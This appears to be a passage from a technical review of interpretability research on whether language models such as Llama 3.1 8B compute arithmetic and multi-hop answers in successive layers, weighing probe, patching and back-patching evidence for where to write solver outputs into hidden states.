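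The transformer encoder made far fewer errors, but its system also wrote the answer fifteen layers earlier, so these results cannot separate the effects of better reading and depth. Square modulo may have improved because the solver received the right numbers, or because the model can more easily use an answer written at layer 2 on that task. Reading with the transformer encoder at layer 2 and writing at layer 17 would distinguish these possibilities.

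### Why a finished answer might still get lost

The number of steps in the original algorithm should not affect whether later stages disturb the solution. In square modulo, the solver has already squared the number and taken the remainder by the time it writes. The model only has to turn a vector for 16 into the token "16", and the decoder writes the same vector whether 16 came from square modulo or from XOR. The layers above 17 make this conversion correctly on 99.4% of XOR problems.

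The reply is that the layers above the write site keep processing the question. They can still read the two numbers by attending to earlier positions, and they add their own results to the running sum. If these results favour a wrong number strongly enough, they can outweigh the solver's answer. Whether this happens depends on how strongly the model's own computation favours its answer, which may be unrelated to the number of steps.

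The plain model's losses roughly measure that preference, and they are not unusually high on square modulo. On XOR, the plain model has a loss of 10.6, so it gives the correct token almost no probability, yet the solver overcomes this nearly every time. On multiplication, the loss is 9.3, and the solver succeeds on 95.6% of problems. On square modulo, the loss is only 5.1, so the solver has less to overcome, at least at the output, but it does much worse. Competition could still be stronger on square modulo if the relevant layers respond to the written vector itself in some harmful way, which the plain model's losses would not show.

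Staging is a separate question, and there is some evidence of it on tasks the model can do. For example, Feucht and colleagues found that on questions about weekdays, the answer appears at the last position only around layer 18. The plain model scores 7% on square modulo, so any stages there mostly fail to produce the answer.

One site could be enough even if stages exist and disturb the solution. Only the layers above the write site can disturb it, so the intervention could write later, after the stage that causes the problem. Several sites would have an advantage only if no single depth worked, for example because the last few layers cannot turn the decoder's vector into a token and the layers before them corrupt it.

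Dhanraj's proposal also repeats the final answer at every depth. For 31 squared mod 45, each decoder would receive 16, and none would receive the square, 961. If some layer reads the square in order to reduce it, this design would not supply it. Repeating the answer could still help by strengthening its signal, but giving the decoder more than half the weight in the average at layer 17 could do the same.

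### The missing control

All these uncertainties come from testing the reader, the solver and the writer together. An experiment would separate them if it left out the encoder, wrote the true answer into one layer at a time, and measured how often the model output it.

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports the closest of several related experiments, a patching study of three-digit addition in Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B. The experimenters overwrote the last position's hidden state at one layer with the state from another addition problem, then checked whether the model output the other problem's sum. In the early layers this had almost no effect, and the other positions controlled the answer. From about layer 16, overwriting the last position alone was enough to make the model output the other problem's sum.

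An answer written before layer 16 may still have an effect, even though patching there does not show one, because the donor state probably does not contain the sum yet. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that in Llama 3 8B, probes can first read the answer reliably at the last position, and the analysis there begins at layer 16. Patching at layer 2 therefore supplies no answer, but the solver does, and it worked on most tasks with the transformer encoder.

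*The Validation Gap* (2025) describes an early write that does carry an answer. The models had to judge whether a worked solution to an arithmetic problem was correct. The experimenters took a hidden state from a late layer, where a probe can read the correct result, and added it at layer 1 or 2. Three small models improved significantly, while Llama 3.2 3B, which received its layer 16 state at layer 2, improved only modestly. Early layers can evidently make some use of a result from much later in the stack, but the models here only had to check an answer, not output it.

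Two further experiments use multi-step problems. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes taking states from a run in which the model reasons step by step and inserting them at the last position of a run that asks for only the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this at layers 27, 29 and 31 of Llama 3.1 8B and records which states lead to the correct answer. These states come from the model's own reasoning and may contain partial work as well as an answer. A success shows that the later layers could use what the state contained, but a failure may only mean that the chosen state did not hold the solution.

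To run the missing control, an experimenter would encode the known answer in a symbolic vector and train a separate decoder for each of the 32 layers, training them all equally. The experimenter should keep some answers out of the training set to check that the decoders build numbers from digits and have not memorised them. The result would be a curve of accuracy against write depth for each task. Success just before the output would mean little, since almost no computation remains there.

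If square modulo scored about as well as XOR at layer 17, misreading would explain the original result. If it stayed near 59% there but did well at some other layer, the choice of depth would matter, but one site would still be enough. The results would support using several sites only if no single layer did well but two or more together did. The comparison would also have to match the total strength of the writes and the number of trained weights, because two decoders have twice as many weights as one.

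A smaller version needs no training. An experimenter could give the existing layer 17 decoder the correct answers to the square modulo problems and count how many of the 41% of failures remain.

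## What can be read at a layer, and what the model uses

To compute 31 squared mod 45 by hand, a person first squares 31 to get 961, then reduces 961 mod 45. The case for several write sites assumes that a transformer has similar steps. Researchers have looked for such steps in several kinds of arithmetic, using both probes and interventions.

### Two written steps can be one step for a network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 and worked out how it did so. Given 80 and 50, the network outputs 17 without computing 130, the sum from which a person would subtract 113.

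Its starting vectors turn each input a into values of cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. This places the inputs around a circle, like hours on a clock face, so that counting up 113 places leads back to the start. Attention and the feed-forward block then combine the two inputs using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

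The output matrix gives every candidate answer c a score that is approximately a weighted sum of terms cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each value of k that the network uses. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, that is, when c is the correct remainder. The network in the main experiment uses five values of k, or frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Adding 5 and 4 modulo 7 shows why one frequency is not enough. The sum is 9, so the answer is 2.

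| Candidate c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than its neighbours, and adding k = 2 widens the lead to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more modulo 113, where a single frequency would give the right answer a score of 1 and the runner-up 0.998.

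These scores are the same for 9 and 2, because every cosine repeats after seven places. An experimenter would therefore have no unreduced sum to overwrite.

The evidence for this account is causal as well as descriptive. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the network's loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, still presents this account as the algorithm that such networks learn.

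Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) point out in *Arithmetic with Language Models* that the small network's mechanism does not carry over to other moduli, because the trained weights encode one particular modulus. With a fixed modulus, square modulo would be even easier than addition, because the remainder of x² would depend on a single token, whose starting vector could already contain it. This limit matters for Llama because the modulus in Dhanraj and Eliasmith's problems is a second number that changes from question to question, so the model has to combine the two numbers at some layer. The small network shows that the number of written steps is a poor guide to the number of steps a model takes, but it does not show that Llama could do square modulo in one step.

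*Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) describes a network trained from scratch on a harder operation, a^b mod c. The experimenters patched attention heads and found a subset that computes ordinary powers accurately without many of the heads in the early layers. They tested this only on problems where a^b needs no reduction, so the result does not show that the network also forms a^b as a first stage when a^b is larger than c.

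### Readable intermediate results that the output does not use

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task whose written algorithm has several distinct intermediate results. The network receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and must give that digit of N written in base B:

answer = floor(N / B^D) mod B

Take N = 871, B = 9 and D = 2. Then B^D is 81, 871/81 is about 10.75, rounding down gives 10, and 10 mod 9 is 1. (In base 9, 871 is 1167, and D counts from the right starting at 0.)

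They trained three ten-layer transformers from different random starting weights, with N up to 999 and B from 2 to 30. The networks gave the exact answer 99.83% of the time on combinations of N and B held out of training. The prompt lists the digits of N, then those of B, then D, and ends with a marker after which the network writes a two-digit answer. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so D's position is the earliest one that can hold a quantity depending on all three inputs.

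Linear probes found every intermediate result. For each one, the table gives R², the share of its variance that the probe explains. The last column shows how well a linear formula predicts each result from N, B and D alone. Layer numbers in this study run from 0 to 9.

| Quantity | Where the probe does best | R² from hidden state | R² from the raw inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | D's position, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
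| N / B^D | D's position, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| floor(N / B^D) | D's position, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | First answer digit's position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

This matches the order of the written algorithm, with the power first, then the quotient, and the answer at the end. However, Darade and Thorat ran the same probes on the networks before training and could already read the intermediate results, in some cases nearly as well as afterwards. Training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one for B^D at layer 0, but at most a third of the gap for the two quotients. An untrained transformer already mixes the contents of earlier positions and passes them through random nonlinear functions, and a linear probe can evidently recover a quotient from the result.

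They then tested what information the output positions, which produce the answer, get from D's position. They first blocked attention from the output positions to D's position at some layers but not others.

| Layers blocked | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83 |
| 0–1 | 73.08 |
| 0–2 | 55.85 |
| 4–9 | 99.75 |
| 2–9 | 91.04 |
| 1–9 | 35.06 |
| All | 32.06 |

Blocking layers 2 to 9 lowers the score by about nine points, and blocking layer 1 as well lowers it by another 56. Attention in layer 1 reads the output of layer 0, where the quotients are not yet at their most readable. This suggests that the output positions may be taking something other than the quotients. But the quotients are already quite readable at that point, so blocking alone cannot establish which information the output positions take.

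Patching can show what the model uses. Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions read from D's position with what they would have read there in a donor problem, and changed nothing else. The donor problems had the same N and B but a different D. Making this replacement at layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer in 67.6% of cases and the original answer in 25.1%. The rate of donor answers ranged from 43% to 81% across the three networks. Making the replacement at every layer produced the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases.

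The layer 1 swap left D's own hidden state intact, so the output positions kept reading the original D at all the other layers. The result therefore does not show that intervening at one layer is not enough. A different single-layer intervention would overwrite the hidden state at D's position with the donor's, just after layer 0. Because N and B are the same in both problems, every later state at that position would match the donor's, and the output positions would read the donor's D from layer 1 to layer 9. Only the reading at layer 0 would be unchanged, and blocking that one had no effect. This single overwrite should therefore have almost the same effect as changing all ten readings.

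The decisive comparison used donors that differed from the original problem in only one input, with the reading changed at every layer. In the example above, a donor with N = 400 would have a quotient of about 4.9, so output positions that relied on the quotient would give 4. A donor with B = 10 would have a B^D of 100, so output positions that relied on B^D would give 8. The networks kept the original answer in 100% of cases when only N or only B differed, and switched to the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases when only D differed. The output positions get the choice of digit from D's position. They do not take the quotients or B^D from there, although a probe can read all of them at that position.

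Darade and Thorat searched for a sparse circuit and got a compatible result. They worked backwards from the output, keeping only the attention connections whose removal lowered accuracy. With about 28% of the possible connections between positions, the networks still answered 93.4% of problems correctly. In these circuits, N, B and D reach the output positions by mostly separate routes and first combine there. Of the 18 connections found across the three networks, 17 appeared in all three.

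Darade and Thorat leave open whether the networks ever compute a quotient. They did not work out what happens at the output positions, where a division could take place, and their search finds a sufficient circuit, which may not be the only one. The networks are also small and were trained only on this task. Even so, the results show how a probe can mislead someone choosing where to intervene. D's position at layer 2 is the best place to read the quotient, but writing a corrected quotient there should have no effect. Dhanraj and Eliasmith chose layer 17 of Llama by a similar measure.

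### Reading intermediate values in pretrained models

Large pretrained models also show intermediate values. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2 3B expressions with three numbers from 1 to 9 and two operators, such as "2 + 3 * 3 =". The model should multiply first, so 9 is the intermediate value and 11 the answer. Of the 8,547 expressions, they analysed the 4,401 that the model answered correctly.

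The main tool was the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring matrix to the hidden state at an earlier layer to show which token the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. In 2,799 cases, or 63.6%, the intermediate value was the top token at some layer between 16 and 27. It always reached the top after a feed-forward block and never directly after attention. This is evidence that the value can be read from the hidden state, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. A useful baseline would be how often an unrelated number of similar size becomes the top token somewhere in the same twelve layers.

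Linear probes predicted the intermediate value well from just after layer 0, but this does not establish that the model had computed the value by then. A sum is a linear function of the two numbers, and for independent digits from 1 to 9, a linear function also explains 88% of the variance in their product. A probe could therefore score highly by reading only the two digits, even if the model had not multiplied them.

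Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also intervened by setting the attention output to zero at one layer at a time. The model got 95.7% of the expressions wrong without attention at layer 0, 42.2% without it at layer 1, and between 21% and 24% without it at layer 5 or 7. Removing attention after layer 19 had little effect. Some of these ablations also made the intermediate value appear less often, although the paper is inconsistent about which (layers 5, 11 and 19 in the text, but 9, 13 and 19 in a figure caption). The experiments test the causal effect of attention, not of the intermediate value itself. Removing attention also keeps the numbers and operators from reaching the last position, so both the intermediate value and the answer could suffer even if neither depended on the other.

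Another intervention exchanged selected coordinates between the hidden states of "+" and "*". In some expressions, this made the model output the result of working in the wrong order, which for "3 + 4 * 5 =" would be 35 instead of 23. The coordinates were chosen by how much each one raised the score of the wrong-order answer, so the experiment shows that the operators' states can control the order of operations. Neither intervention replaced the intermediate value itself. In "2 + 3 * 3 =", for instance, replacing the intermediate 9 with an 8 should change the answer from 11 to 10 if the model uses that value.

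Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, read whole symbolic structures. Like the layer-17 encoder, their probe maps hidden states to a vector in a vector symbolic algebra, here one with entries of 1 and −1 that binds two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry. For the unfinished analogy "Denmark : krone = Mexico :", the target vector is

Denmark ⊙ krone + Mexico ⊙ peso

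and unbinding Mexico from it should return peso. Across six models with between 355 million and 109 billion parameters, the probe returned the right word first in 83% of cases on average.

This probe takes the last position's states from the middle of the stack to the top, groups them into five clusters, and adds up the cluster averages, whereas the layer-17 encoder reads a single layer. Because the probe combines layers, a success does not show which layer holds the word and cannot help anyone choose where to intervene. The probe also did badly on arithmetic analogies such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", finding no concept in 88% of cases with Llama 4 Scout and 91% with OLMo 2.

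It is also unclear whether the language model or the encoder completes the analogy. The encoder is a nonlinear network with at least 55 million parameters. Bronzini and colleagues trained it on vectors that include the correct answer, and their test prompts put the same word pairs into a new sentence form, so the encoder could have learned that Mexico goes with peso. The probe recovered the right word in 70% of the cases where Llama 4 Scout did not rank it among its top five. Either the model represented the word but failed to output it, or the encoder supplied it. Bronzini and colleagues describe their main evidence as observational, and only a causal test could distinguish these explanations.

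### Changing one digit of an answer

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) directly changed parts of the computation in pretrained models to test whether a model that outputs a three-digit sum as one token still works it out digit by digit. "Modular" here means made of separate modules. In Llama 3 8B, they looked for feed-forward neurons whose activity depends on one digit place, such as those that respond alike to every problem with 7 + 1 in the units. They then ran the model on 347 + 231, which is 578, while giving the units neurons the activity they have for 261 + 512, which is 773. If the units have their own circuit, the output should be 573.

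In Llama 3 8B, swapping the neurons for the units digit gave exactly the intended number in 51% of addition problems, compared with 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the much larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were 15% to 33.5%. Where the swap raised the probability of another number, the increase went mainly to the number with just the targeted digit changed. This is causal and fairly specific evidence for separate digit circuits.

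These circuits run in parallel rather than in successive stages. Even carrying, which links one digit to the next, seems to happen elsewhere. When the donor problem had a carry out of the units, as in 347 + 415, the swap favoured 572, which has the new units digit and the old tens digit, over 582. The tests cover only addition and subtraction, and they intervene at far more than a single site. The swaps covered layers 15 or 16 to 24, and on average about 60% of the feed-forward neurons in a layer belonged to one of the three circuits.

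A digit can also be edited at a single layer, once the sum has formed. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* computed an average direction in the hidden state for each value of a digit. To turn 423 into 453, one subtracts the direction for a 2 in the tens place and adds the direction for a 5, at the last position of one layer from 17 upwards. This worked when the directions came from sums with the same hundreds digit as the sum being edited. Directions learned with one hundreds digit mostly failed with another, until they were rotated using a rotation fitted to that pair of hundreds digits.

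Dhanraj and Eliasmith's decoder adds the same vector for a 5 in the tens place whatever the hundreds digit is. The model's own vector for that 5 depends on the hundreds digit, and increasingly so in deeper layers. The decoder's high scores on most tasks show that layers above 17 can still use vectors that ignore the other digits. But these vectors may work less well the more they differ from the model's own. If so, a fixed decoder should work better soon after layer 16 than near the top.

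### Two-step arithmetic with causal evidence

Feucht and colleagues' swaps between addition and calendar questions provide the clearest causal evidence that a pretrained model does a two-step calculation involving a remainder. Llama 3.1 8B computes the sum 14 before it reaches February, whereas a small network trained on modular addition would compute 2 directly.

This is because Llama also stores numbers as positions on circles, but its circles repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, in keeping with decimal notation. The numbers 14 and 2 would be the same point on a circle of 12 but are different points on a circle of 10, so later layers can use the unreduced sum and an experimenter can change it. A circle for the resulting month, weekday or hour becomes reliably readable at the last position only around layers 22 to 25.

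The addition itself depends heavily on 28 neurons in the feed-forward block of layer 18, about 0.2% of that block. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. When Feucht and colleagues instead set all the block's other neurons to zero, accuracy was still 86%. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours.

Most of the model's mistakes come from the second step, converting the sum to a month. It answers every months question correctly when the sum is at most 12, but only 55% when the sum is larger and has to wrap round. Feucht and colleagues took the layer 18 state from months questions that the model had answered wrongly and inserted it into addition prompts. In 63% of these swaps the model output the correct sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". Writing the correct sum into layer 18 would not repair such an answer, since the sum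 is already there. Repairing it would require inserting the correct month or changing the conversion.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a second step that the model has to pick up from the prompt. The answers in the prompt's examples are all one too high, as in "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", so the expected answer to "3+3=" is 7. Gemma 2 9B gave the expected answer in 86% of cases after 16 examples. Using patching, Ye and colleagues traced the extra 1 mainly to six attention heads, the units that work in parallel within a layer's attention. When they replaced the output of these heads with their output on a prompt of ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six randomly chosen heads changed little.

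The model can therefore do the addition without the added 1, and it can also apply the 1 where there is no addition. Ye and colleagues took the output of these six heads and three weaker ones and added it to the model's activations on a prompt that only repeats numbers, such as "2=2" followed by "3=". Together, the heads' outputs favoured the next number up, here 4. They also found the mechanism in base-8 addition, which the model can treat as ordinary addition followed by a correction.

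Several heads each do part of the step. One promotes the number above the current one, another suppresses the current number, and a third promotes all larger digits. The heads are spread over several layers, including 25, 32 and 39. Replacing the direct contribution of one of the strongest, in layer 39, moved the output scores only 27% of the way back to ordinary addition.

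## Whether the steps of a computation follow one another through the layers

When Llama 3.1 8B answers a question about months, it computes a sum several layers before it converts that sum into a month. The argument for several write sites rests on the assumption that models generally do multi-step work this way, with each step in a later layer than the one before. Most research on this assumption uses factual questions, whose intermediate results are easy to name and recognise.

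### Two-hop questions and the window between the hops

To complete the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" in one forward pass, a model has to find that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and then that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. Each lookup is a hop, so this is a two-hop question. Lennon, who appears in neither the question nor the answer, is the bridge entity. He is an intermediate result, like 961 in the calculation of 31 squared mod 45.

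If the hops run in order, replacing the bridge entity can change the answer only within a certain range of layers. Suppose Lennon appears in the hidden state at layer 9, and layers 14 to 16 look up the spouse. Replacing Lennon with Paul McCartney after layer 11 should make the model name McCartney's spouse. Making the replacement after layer 5 would be too early, because the next few layers would still add Lennon. By layer 20 it would be too late, because the hidden state would already contain Yoko Ono.

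A question with three hops has two bridge entities and so two windows. If these windows don't overlap, no single layer works for changing both entities. In a simple chain, however, changing the second is enough, since the last lookup depends only on it. An intervention that writes a finished answer, as Dhanraj and Eliasmith's did, doesn't need to fall in a window between steps.

### The order of the hops in Llama and Pythia

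In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and gave them to six pretrained models. They removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, for example if it completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono.

They used a method called Patchscopes to find the depth of each hop. The experimenter copies a hidden state from the question into a second prompt, which lists names with short descriptions, at the position where the next name should be. If the model then describes John Lennon, the copied state contained Lennon in a form the model can use. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable, for questions the model answered correctly.

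| Model | Layers in the model | Bridge entity at "Imagine" | Bridge entity at the last position | Answer at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge entity is readable at the end of its own phrase several layers before the answer is readable at the last position, as staging predicts. The results at the last position alone fit staging less well. If that position first received Lennon and then looked up his spouse, Lennon should be readable there before Yoko Ono, but in three of the four Llama models the answer is readable first on average. These averages may mislead because they cover different sets of questions. In the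 Llama models, the bridge entity was readable at the last position in fewer than half of the correctly answered questions.

Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from the last position to the end of the first hop, seven layers at a time. In 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, either the blocking changed the answer or one of two reading methods found the bridge entity arriving at the last position. These percentages combine a causal test with two methods that only read the state, so they don't show how often the answer depended on the transfer.

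### Running the middle layers twice

Models sometimes fail a two-hop question even though they answer each hop correctly on its own. Biran and colleagues suspected that in such cases the bridge entity forms too late. The fact about Lennon's spouse, for example, may be stored only in lower layers that have already run. In four of the six models, the bridge entity became readable later on average in failed questions than in successful ones. In Llama 3 8B, the average was layer 8.9 for successful questions and 11.9 for failed ones. In the other two models, the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier on average in failed questions.

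They tested the idea with back-patching. They ran the model on a question, saved the hidden state at one position after a late layer, and reran the question with that state inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. The layers in between then processed it a second time. Depending on the model and position, this produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the model had originally answered wrong. In Llama 3 8B, the rates were 39% at the end of the first hop and 47% at the last position.

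These rates count a question as fixed if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers offers 496 pairs, so each failed question got hundreds of further attempts, and some may have succeeded by luck. Inserting unrelated or slightly noisy states at the same pairs of layers would show how many did. In Llama 2 13B, the successes at the last position mostly come from moving a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, as expected. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical method, because only some pairs work and nobody knows in advance which ones.

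Back-patching writes at a single site, so where it works, one write is enough to repair a two-step computation. But the right depth may differ between questions, and a system with a fixed write layer cannot adjust to that.

### Small networks that take about one step per layer

Pretrained models have seen so much text that it is hard to know which questions they answer by following the hops. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training small GPT-2-style networks from scratch on facts and questions about invented people. The facts were statements such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and the questions had two, three or four hops, as in "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The test questions combined the facts in ways absent from training.

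Their patching test measures the window directly. For example, a four-hop question might lead from Jennifer to Robert and then through three more people. The donor question has someone else in Robert's place but then passes through the same three people, so both questions have the same answer. The experimenter copies the donor's state at the last position into the original run, one layer at a time. If the network has not yet used Robert, it continues from the wrong person, and the probability of the right answer falls. If it has already moved on to the next person, who is the same in both questions, nothing should change.

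In a 12-layer network, changing the first person mattered most in layer 1 and had little effect in higher layers. Changing the second person mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing the third and fourth mattered in later layers. Probes could recover all four people from the last position but little about them from earlier positions. In this network, the steps follow one another through the layers, and a change to an intermediate result has to be made at the right depth.

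Yao and colleagues then varied the number of layers, using a smaller set of people and relations. The table gives accuracy on test questions, where guessing would score about 2%.

| Hops | 2 layers (%) | 3 layers (%) | 4 layers (%) | 5 layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

To score above 90%, a network needed three layers for two hops, four layers for three hops and five layers for four hops. The paper describes these runs as preliminary. Every network also received the amount of training data that was enough for 12 layers, so the shallower networks might have improved with more data.

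They prove, too, that the number of layers must grow with the number of hops, on the assumption that the attention weights don't depend on the person named in the question. The relations come before that person in the prompt, so the positions holding the relations cannot take the person into account. The few remaining positions must therefore receive enough information to identify the whole chain of relations. For a suitably chosen set of relations, k hops allow so many different chains that identifying one takes more than k/2 bits. A network with L layers, H attention heads per layer and vectors of d numbers, each stored in p bits, can deliver at most 4LpdH bits. Putting the two together gives

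L ≥ k / (8pdH)

This bound is far too weak to explain the table. For the 12-layer network, d is 768 and H is 12. With 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the bound does not rule out a single layer for any chain of up to about 1.2 million hops. The only evidence that a fourth hop requires a fifth layer comes from the experiments.

Learning to work in stages also took a lot of data. With the larger set of people and relations, 20,000 questions were enough for two hops, but four hops took 2 million. Training first on shorter chains reduced this to about 100,000 four-hop questions, plus the shorter ones.

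### A network that finds the bridge but cannot use it

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer network on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-hop questions. They kept 2,000 of the facts out of the questions, so these appeared in training only as single facts. The network eventually learned to use one of these facts as the first hop of a new question, but never as the second.

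The logit lens showed the transition between the hops at layer 5. By that layer, the bridge entity has a high probability at the position of the first relation. Above it, the answer's probability begins to rise at the position of the second relation. To check that the later layers use the bridge entity's state, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a state for the same entity taken from a different fact. As training went on, the network gave the right answer more often after this swap, while replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy.

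Zhang and colleagues think the failures occur because the upper layers never learn to look up the withheld facts from a hidden state. When the network answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduces this conversion almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the layers from 5 upwards on the withheld facts, presented as hidden states, accuracy rose substantially.

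A second remedy was to make the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the network runs the same layers twice. The lookup learned in the lower layers can then also be applied to the bridge entity, as in back-patching but without manual intervention. This network answered 97% of questions correctly when only the second hop used a withheld fact, and 84% when both hops did.

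In the network without the loop, the bridge entity at layer 5 is already correct, so writing the correct one there should not help. An intervention would have to supply the final answer, or write the bridge entity at a layer early enough for the layers that hold the second fact to process it. Llama's wrong answers about months are similar, in that the sum was often correct.

### Steps that run in parallel

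A transformer can also solve problems that have more steps than it has layers. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer network to find paths through trees with 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's connections in shuffled order, then the goal, then the root, where the path starts. The network wrote the complete path correctly for 99.7% of new trees.

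The network that Brinkmann and colleagues studied works backwards from the goal. The first layer joins the two ends of each connection into one state, and each of the next five layers can climb one level of the tree. To test this, they replaced each layer's attention output with the output from a different tree that had the same node at the relevant level. If a layer only finds that node, the swap should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept almost all of its performance.

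Longer paths don't fit into five layers, so the network climbs from several nodes at once, stores pieces of the path at positions in the prompt whose tokens it no longer needs, and then joins the pieces at the last position. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the states at those positions after layer 4, paths of up to four steps were unaffected and paths of five steps barely changed, but performance on longer paths fell significantly. As a fallback, the network also favours the current node's children if they lead further down the tree.

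Here an intervention could miss part of the computation for a reason unrelated to depth. A change at the last position after layer 3 does not alter the pieces stored at other positions, which the network merges in later. This case supports intervening at several positions more clearly than intervening at several layers. The network is also very small and has only one task, and the detailed analysis covers only prompts that list the connections from the leaves up to the root.

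### Answers that become readable before the bridge entity

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, repeated the Patchscopes readings on longer chains in GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, using questions with up to four hops from the MQuAKE dataset. In Llama 3 8B, the answers to four-hop questions appeared in earlier layers than the answers to two-hop questions, although they should appear in later layers if each hop can start only after the previous one finishes.

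| Hops | First bridge entity becomes readable (average layer) | Answer becomes readable (average layer) | Questions where the answer came first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70 |

The first bridge entity is read at the end of the question's subject, and the answer is read at the last position. The percentages cover only the questions where both were readable, of which 116 have four hops. In GPT-J, the answer appeared in a later layer than the first bridge entity, on average, for every number of hops.

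Liu and colleagues propose that feed-forward blocks in the early layers recall many facts associated with the words so far, including facts from late in the chain, and that attention in deeper layers then extracts the ones that fit the question. An apparent sequence of hops would be only the most common of several routes. This account can also explain why back-patching works, since putting a late state into an early layer would strengthen the recall of the answer. The success of back-patching therefore doesn't show which of the two accounts is right.

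However, an answer readable at layer 4 may be little more than a guess. The method records the earliest layer at which any generated description names the right entity, so one lucky description is enough, and a lucky guess is more likely when there are few candidates, as when a question asks for a continent. Liu and colleagues recognise that shallow states produce noisy descriptions, which often mention common places. They repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of descriptions least similar to the question, and the answer still came first on four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B. But this filter could still let through a guess of the right kind, such as a continent when the question asks for one.

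Their causal test gives limited evidence that the model uses these early answers. They ran each question with noise added to its subject, then copied states from that run into the normal one. In GPT-J, disturbing early layers at the last few positions did more damage than disturbing the subject's position. In Llama 3 8B, where the inversion is strongest, disturbing those layers did much less damage. The test also replaces a whole state, so even the effect in GPT-J could come from something other than an early answer.

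### Harder problems at the same depth

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for stages without trying to read any particular intermediate result. Working mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what the later layers added at later positions in the text. They combined the effects into a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect:

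d = (sum over l of l · e_l) / (sum over l of e_l)

where e_l is the effect of skipping layer l. If longer computations reach deeper into the stack, the score should rise with difficulty. It stayed flat across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across the number of hops in MQuAKE, with 20 examples at each level.

Csordás and colleagues also erased single tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, replacing a token's state at one layer with an average state, to see up to which layer the model still uses the token. In an arithmetic example with several steps, every number mattered until about the middle of the model, and the numbers for later steps did not matter at deeper layers than the others. They conclude that the model isn't composing the steps. They call the result for a two-hop question "somewhat less clear".

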